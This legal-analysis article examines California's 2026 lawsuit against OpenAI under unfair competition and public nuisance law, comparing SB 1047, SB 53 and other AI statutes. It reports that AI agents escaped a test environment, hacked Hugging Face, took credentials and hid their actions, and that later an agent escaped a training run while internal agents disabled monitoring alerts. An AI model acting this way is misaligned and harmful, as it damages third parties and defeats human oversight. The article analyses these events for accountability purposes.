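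| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Breach of the developer's duties, including deploying a model with an unreasonable risk | None | $10 million, then $30 million | Ban on unreasonably risky deployment; injunction |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force from 2027) | The same as SB 53, plus a missing disclosure statement | The same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Ban on deployment without a disclosure statement; no injunction clause |
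| Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) | The same as New York's amended act, plus a missed audit | The same as SB 53 | The same as New York's amended act | Ban on deployment without a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill, 2026) | None; limits liability for critical harms | Not applicable | None | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, 2025) | Not taking part in government evaluation, or deploying without doing so | None | No maximum; at least $1 million a day | Ban on deployment by developers that do not take part |
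| EU AI Act (enforceable against model providers since August 2026) | Breach of the duties on general-purpose models | None | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn |

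## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests experimental AI models. In July, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) running on those models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days.

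Nobody reported any injuries, and Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets. The hack caused harm, but far less than SB 1047's threshold for critical harm. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over people they say its chatbot hurt or deceived, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's case, by contrast, mostly concerns a danger to people who may never have used OpenAI's products.

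### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting with them. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

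The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the state has not claimed that all 80 were attacks, and an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone.

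Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) described this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

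No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported on the case. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter later that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI does not deny that its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and faster intervention. After California sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

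That complaint has some support. Johnson noted that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But Bonta had said in September that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

Being singled out is a weak legal defense because an attorney general can choose which company to sue first. Common practice is more relevant, because if every lab tests models in a similar way, OpenAI can argue that its methods were reasonable. A judge could still conclude that the whole industry is careless.

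### The Unfair Competition Law

The first of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. The Unfair Competition Law in effect adopts that law's prohibition and adds its own remedies. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on this basis on 29 September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group based its claim on a state law against intentionally accessing other people's computers without permission. No person instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether knowingly running a dangerous test is enough to show intent.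 OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit".

**A fraudulent practice** is one likely to deceive the public. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone believed a statement or lost money because of it. The state would compare OpenAI's assurances about its tests with how the company ran them. OpenAI could reply that its statements were true when it made them, or too general for anyone to treat as a promise.

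**An unfair practice** is harder to define, and California courts have used several standards. One weighs the harm a practice does against its benefits. A judge who applied that standard would have to consider how useful OpenAI's tests were and how much safer the company could have made them.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofit had not been hacked, so it claimed that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofit's has some chance. As attorney general, Bonta can sue without having lost anything.

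### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with a community's health, property or comfortable enjoyment of life. The usual examples are local, such as a factory that fills a town with smoke. To win on this claim, the state generally has to prove that:

1. the conduct is harmful to health, or interferes with the use of property or the enjoyment of life;
2. it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time;
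3. the interference is substantial, and unreasonable once a court weighs its harm against the conduct's usefulness;
4. the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

The second requirement could be difficult to meet because the July attack had one main victim. The state answers that any product or service that depends on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. It also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This argument is cleverer than it may seem, because people bear the cost of extra security now, even if no further attack happens. But the state would need evidence that people have spent money because of OpenAI in particular, and not because of the general danger from hackers.

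OpenAI has a reasonable point on the third requirement. The attack began in an evaluation of whether agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and a developer that never ran such tests would know less about its models' dangers. But Bonta's claim, as IBTimes UK describes it, is that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing, not of all testing. If OpenAI could have learned the same things in a properly isolated environment, skipping the isolation had little social value beyond saving time and money.

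California courts have accepted unusual nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the Court of Appeal held companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier despite knowing it was dangerous. More recently, a trial judge let a nuisance claim proceed against PepsiCo over a lawful, commonly used product, and the Court of Appeal declined to review that decision in January 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*. The Chamber had urged the court to reject the claim. The court's refusal to review the case early is little indication of who should win, but it shows that such claims can survive a first challenge. OpenAI's position may be weaker than PepsiCo's because the state objects to how OpenAI ran its tests, not just to its sale of a product.

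### Whether future danger is enough

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can issue an injunction against a company that engages, has engaged or "proposes to engage" in a prohibited practice. The practice must be likely to continue or happen again, but it need not have hurt anyone. Courts can also act against a nuisance before it causes injury, though they generally require harm to be reasonably probable.

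So an apology and a repaired test environment could be OpenAI's best defense against an order. The company had also announced a pause in training its latest models. The state's best evidence is an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before a person intervened.

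In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a judge would have little reason to assume the problem ended in July. Neither episode proves that another serious attack is likely, and OpenAI could point out that it found the September problem quickly.

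A claim based only on future danger would be much weaker. If Bonta had sued in June, before the attack, his only evidence would have been expert predictions that the test environment was inadequate. He could have used the same two laws, but OpenAI would have called the danger speculative, and he would not have had the July attack as evidence that it wasn't.

### What a court could order

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants to make OpenAI use monitoring systems and secure test environments. Under nuisance law, a court order to do this would be for **abatement**, which means ending the nuisance or paying to remove it. In the lead paint case, the companies had to pay into a fund to make homes safe. A court can't abate an attack that ended in July, but it could order OpenAI to fix the testing practices that allowed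 it.

The state also wants restitution, which returns money to the people who paid it, and disgorgement, which takes the profits a company gained from its misconduct, regardless of who paid. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that plaintiffs could not use the Unfair Competition Law to take profits that had not come from them, but a 2023 law gave the attorney general that remedy. Disgorgement may still be hard to use here because an unreleased experimental model earned nothing from customers. The state would have to link some of OpenAI's profits to the unsafe tests or the misleading statements.

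The civil penalties are up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state named two companies, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and reserved the option to add up to 100 other defendants. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. The table shows the maximum if both named companies were liable for every violation. The ways of counting are illustrations and don't come from the state.

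| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI had publicly reported | 27 | $135,000 |
| Each loss of control it allegedly admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action that Hugging Face reconstructed from the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each user misled about safety, if there were a million | 1 million | $5 billion |

Judges have accepted large numbers of violations in deception cases. In 2022 the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. A judge seems unlikely to count every action by a software agent this way.

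The largest possible penalties therefore depend much more on what OpenAI told the public than on how dangerous its tests were. If the company had made no promises about safety, the state would have had no deception claim, and the maximum penalty, counted by incident, would be a few hundred thousand dollars. That amount would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size, though the injunction could matter a great deal.

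### Where SB 53 fits

SB 53 was the first American state law aimed at major developers of advanced AI, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*, and it took effect in January 2026. Yet the caption of the complaint names only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on abating public nuisances. Bonta's opening account of the case does not mention SB 53 or explain why he chose the general laws.

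The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to prove an "unlawful" practice, even though the caption doesn't name the law. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies are in the company's published frontier AI framework, the alleged failure could also violate SB 53.

The general laws have advantages for Bonta, since SB 53 has no injunction clause for unsafe testing and no general duty to make a model safe. OpenAI would probably have contested an SB 53 claim too. In February it disputed a watchdog's claim that it had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

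### Four texts applied to the same facts

The comparison in this part is the author's own analysis. It assumes that the state could prove its main allegations and that the models cost enough to train to count as covered models under SB 1047.

#### SB 1047 before August 2024

SB 1047's duty to install safeguards and its ban on unreasonable risk applied only once a developer released a model or used it beyond training and evaluation. The attack began during an evaluation, so OpenAI would have had a strong argument that neither provision applied to its unreleased model.

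The relevant use under the bill was the *developer's*, and OpenAI was still using the model for a test when the agents left the test environment and started attacking another company. The state could have replied that the evaluation ended at that point, but that argument seems weak to me.

The duty to follow the safety and security protocol also applied during evaluations. If OpenAI's protocol had promised isolated tests and constant monitoring, failing to provide them would have been a violation. Under the 3 July text, the state could then have sought up to $20 million if the model had used $200 million of computing power.

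The state could also have sought a penalty for earlier escapes that hurt nobody, if the same failures had caused them. For an injunction, it would have needed to show that the model had caused one of the listed harms or posed an imminent risk. The agents took login credentials, which probably counted as theft or misappropriation of property.

#### SB 1047 after August 2024

Under the final text, the stolen credentials would have mattered for the penalty instead. The state would have had to prove that OpenAI's violation caused the theft. This would have been easier than in the earlier example of a criminal misusing a model, because OpenAI's own agents took the credentials during its own test and no outsider had chosen to commit a crime.

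So the August amendments might have made little difference to the penalty for the July attack. They would have mattered more for the September episode, because an agent that escapes and uses a chatbot may not have harmed anyone. If so, the state would have had to argue that the escape posed an imminent risk to public safety. But the state could have asked for an injunction over either episode without showing any harm.

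OpenAI would probably also have had to report some of the 80 losses of control within 72 hours, but only those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

#### SB 53

SB 53 applies whether or not OpenAI had released the model, because a developer's framework must also cover risks from using its models internally. The state would need to find a specific promise that OpenAI made in its framework and broke. A broken promise in a blog post would count only if it amounted to a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework.

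The attack itself might not have been reportable, because it injured nobody. But the agents tried to hide what they had done, which fits fairly well within SB 53's exception for models that deceive their developers.

The exception excludes evaluations designed to provoke the behavior. OpenAI could cite this exclusion, but it probably would not apply because the company's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception. The two sides would then have to argue about whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, which the exception also requires.

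#### The general laws

The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law apply to any business at any stage of its work. Bonta does not have to show that a model passed a computing threshold, that OpenAI had released it, or that the company broke a promise in its framework. This breadth also brings uncertainty, because neither law sets a standard for testing an AI model.

| Text | Main question about OpenAI's conduct | Harm needed for a penalty | Maximum penalty | Order to change testing |
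|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 3 July 2024 | Did it carry out its protocol? | None | $20 million for a first violation, if computing cost $200 million | Yes, if the model caused theft or other listed harm, or was an imminent risk |
| SB 1047, final text | Did it carry out its protocol? | Theft or other listed harm, or an imminent risk | The same | Yes, without a harm condition |
| SB 53 | Did it break its framework, mislead the public or fail to report an incident? | None, though few incidents without injury are reportable | $1 million per violation | Not under SB 53 itself |
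| General laws | Did it mislead the public, act unlawfully or unfairly, or create a nuisance? | None under the Unfair Competition Law; nuisance law carries no such penalty | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus any profits | Yes |

### Acting after a limited harm

Suing after a limited attack avoids several problems of waiting for a catastrophe. OpenAI still exists and can pay, and investigators know whose agents were responsible. The state can also demand changes before a larger accident. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after smaller harms had the same purpose, though Bonta is not seeking damages.

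The attack also shows that victims don't always sue. Hugging Face, which the AI chipmaker Nvidia later agreed to buy, indicated that it would not take legal action. In a Politico article that California Political Review carried, Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, said it was important that "somebody do it". If California had relied on the injured company to enforce safety, OpenAI might have faced no claim for this attack.

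But the state sued four months after the attack, although the alleged warning signs appeared weeks before it. A stronger power to sue before harm would not have helped by itself. If OpenAI is right that it did not know its agents had escaped, it could not have told the attorney general, and SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline would not have started running. Only an outside check on the test environment, or an employee who saw the signs and reported them, could have given the state a reason to act in time.

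Courts will also have to make some of the technical judgments that Anthropic wanted to postpone. If Bonta wins, a judge may have to decide how isolated a test environment must be and how quickly a person must stop a run after an alert. The attack is useful evidence of what failed, but not of which replacement would be good enough. An order that only repeated OpenAI's own promises would be easier to write and enforce.

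Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports and admissions. AI companies may publish less if they see such disclosures used in lawsuits, and SB 53 doesn't require them to report most escapes that hurt nobody. A judge could partly solve this for OpenAI by ordering it to report every future loss of control to the state, but the order would not apply to its competitors.
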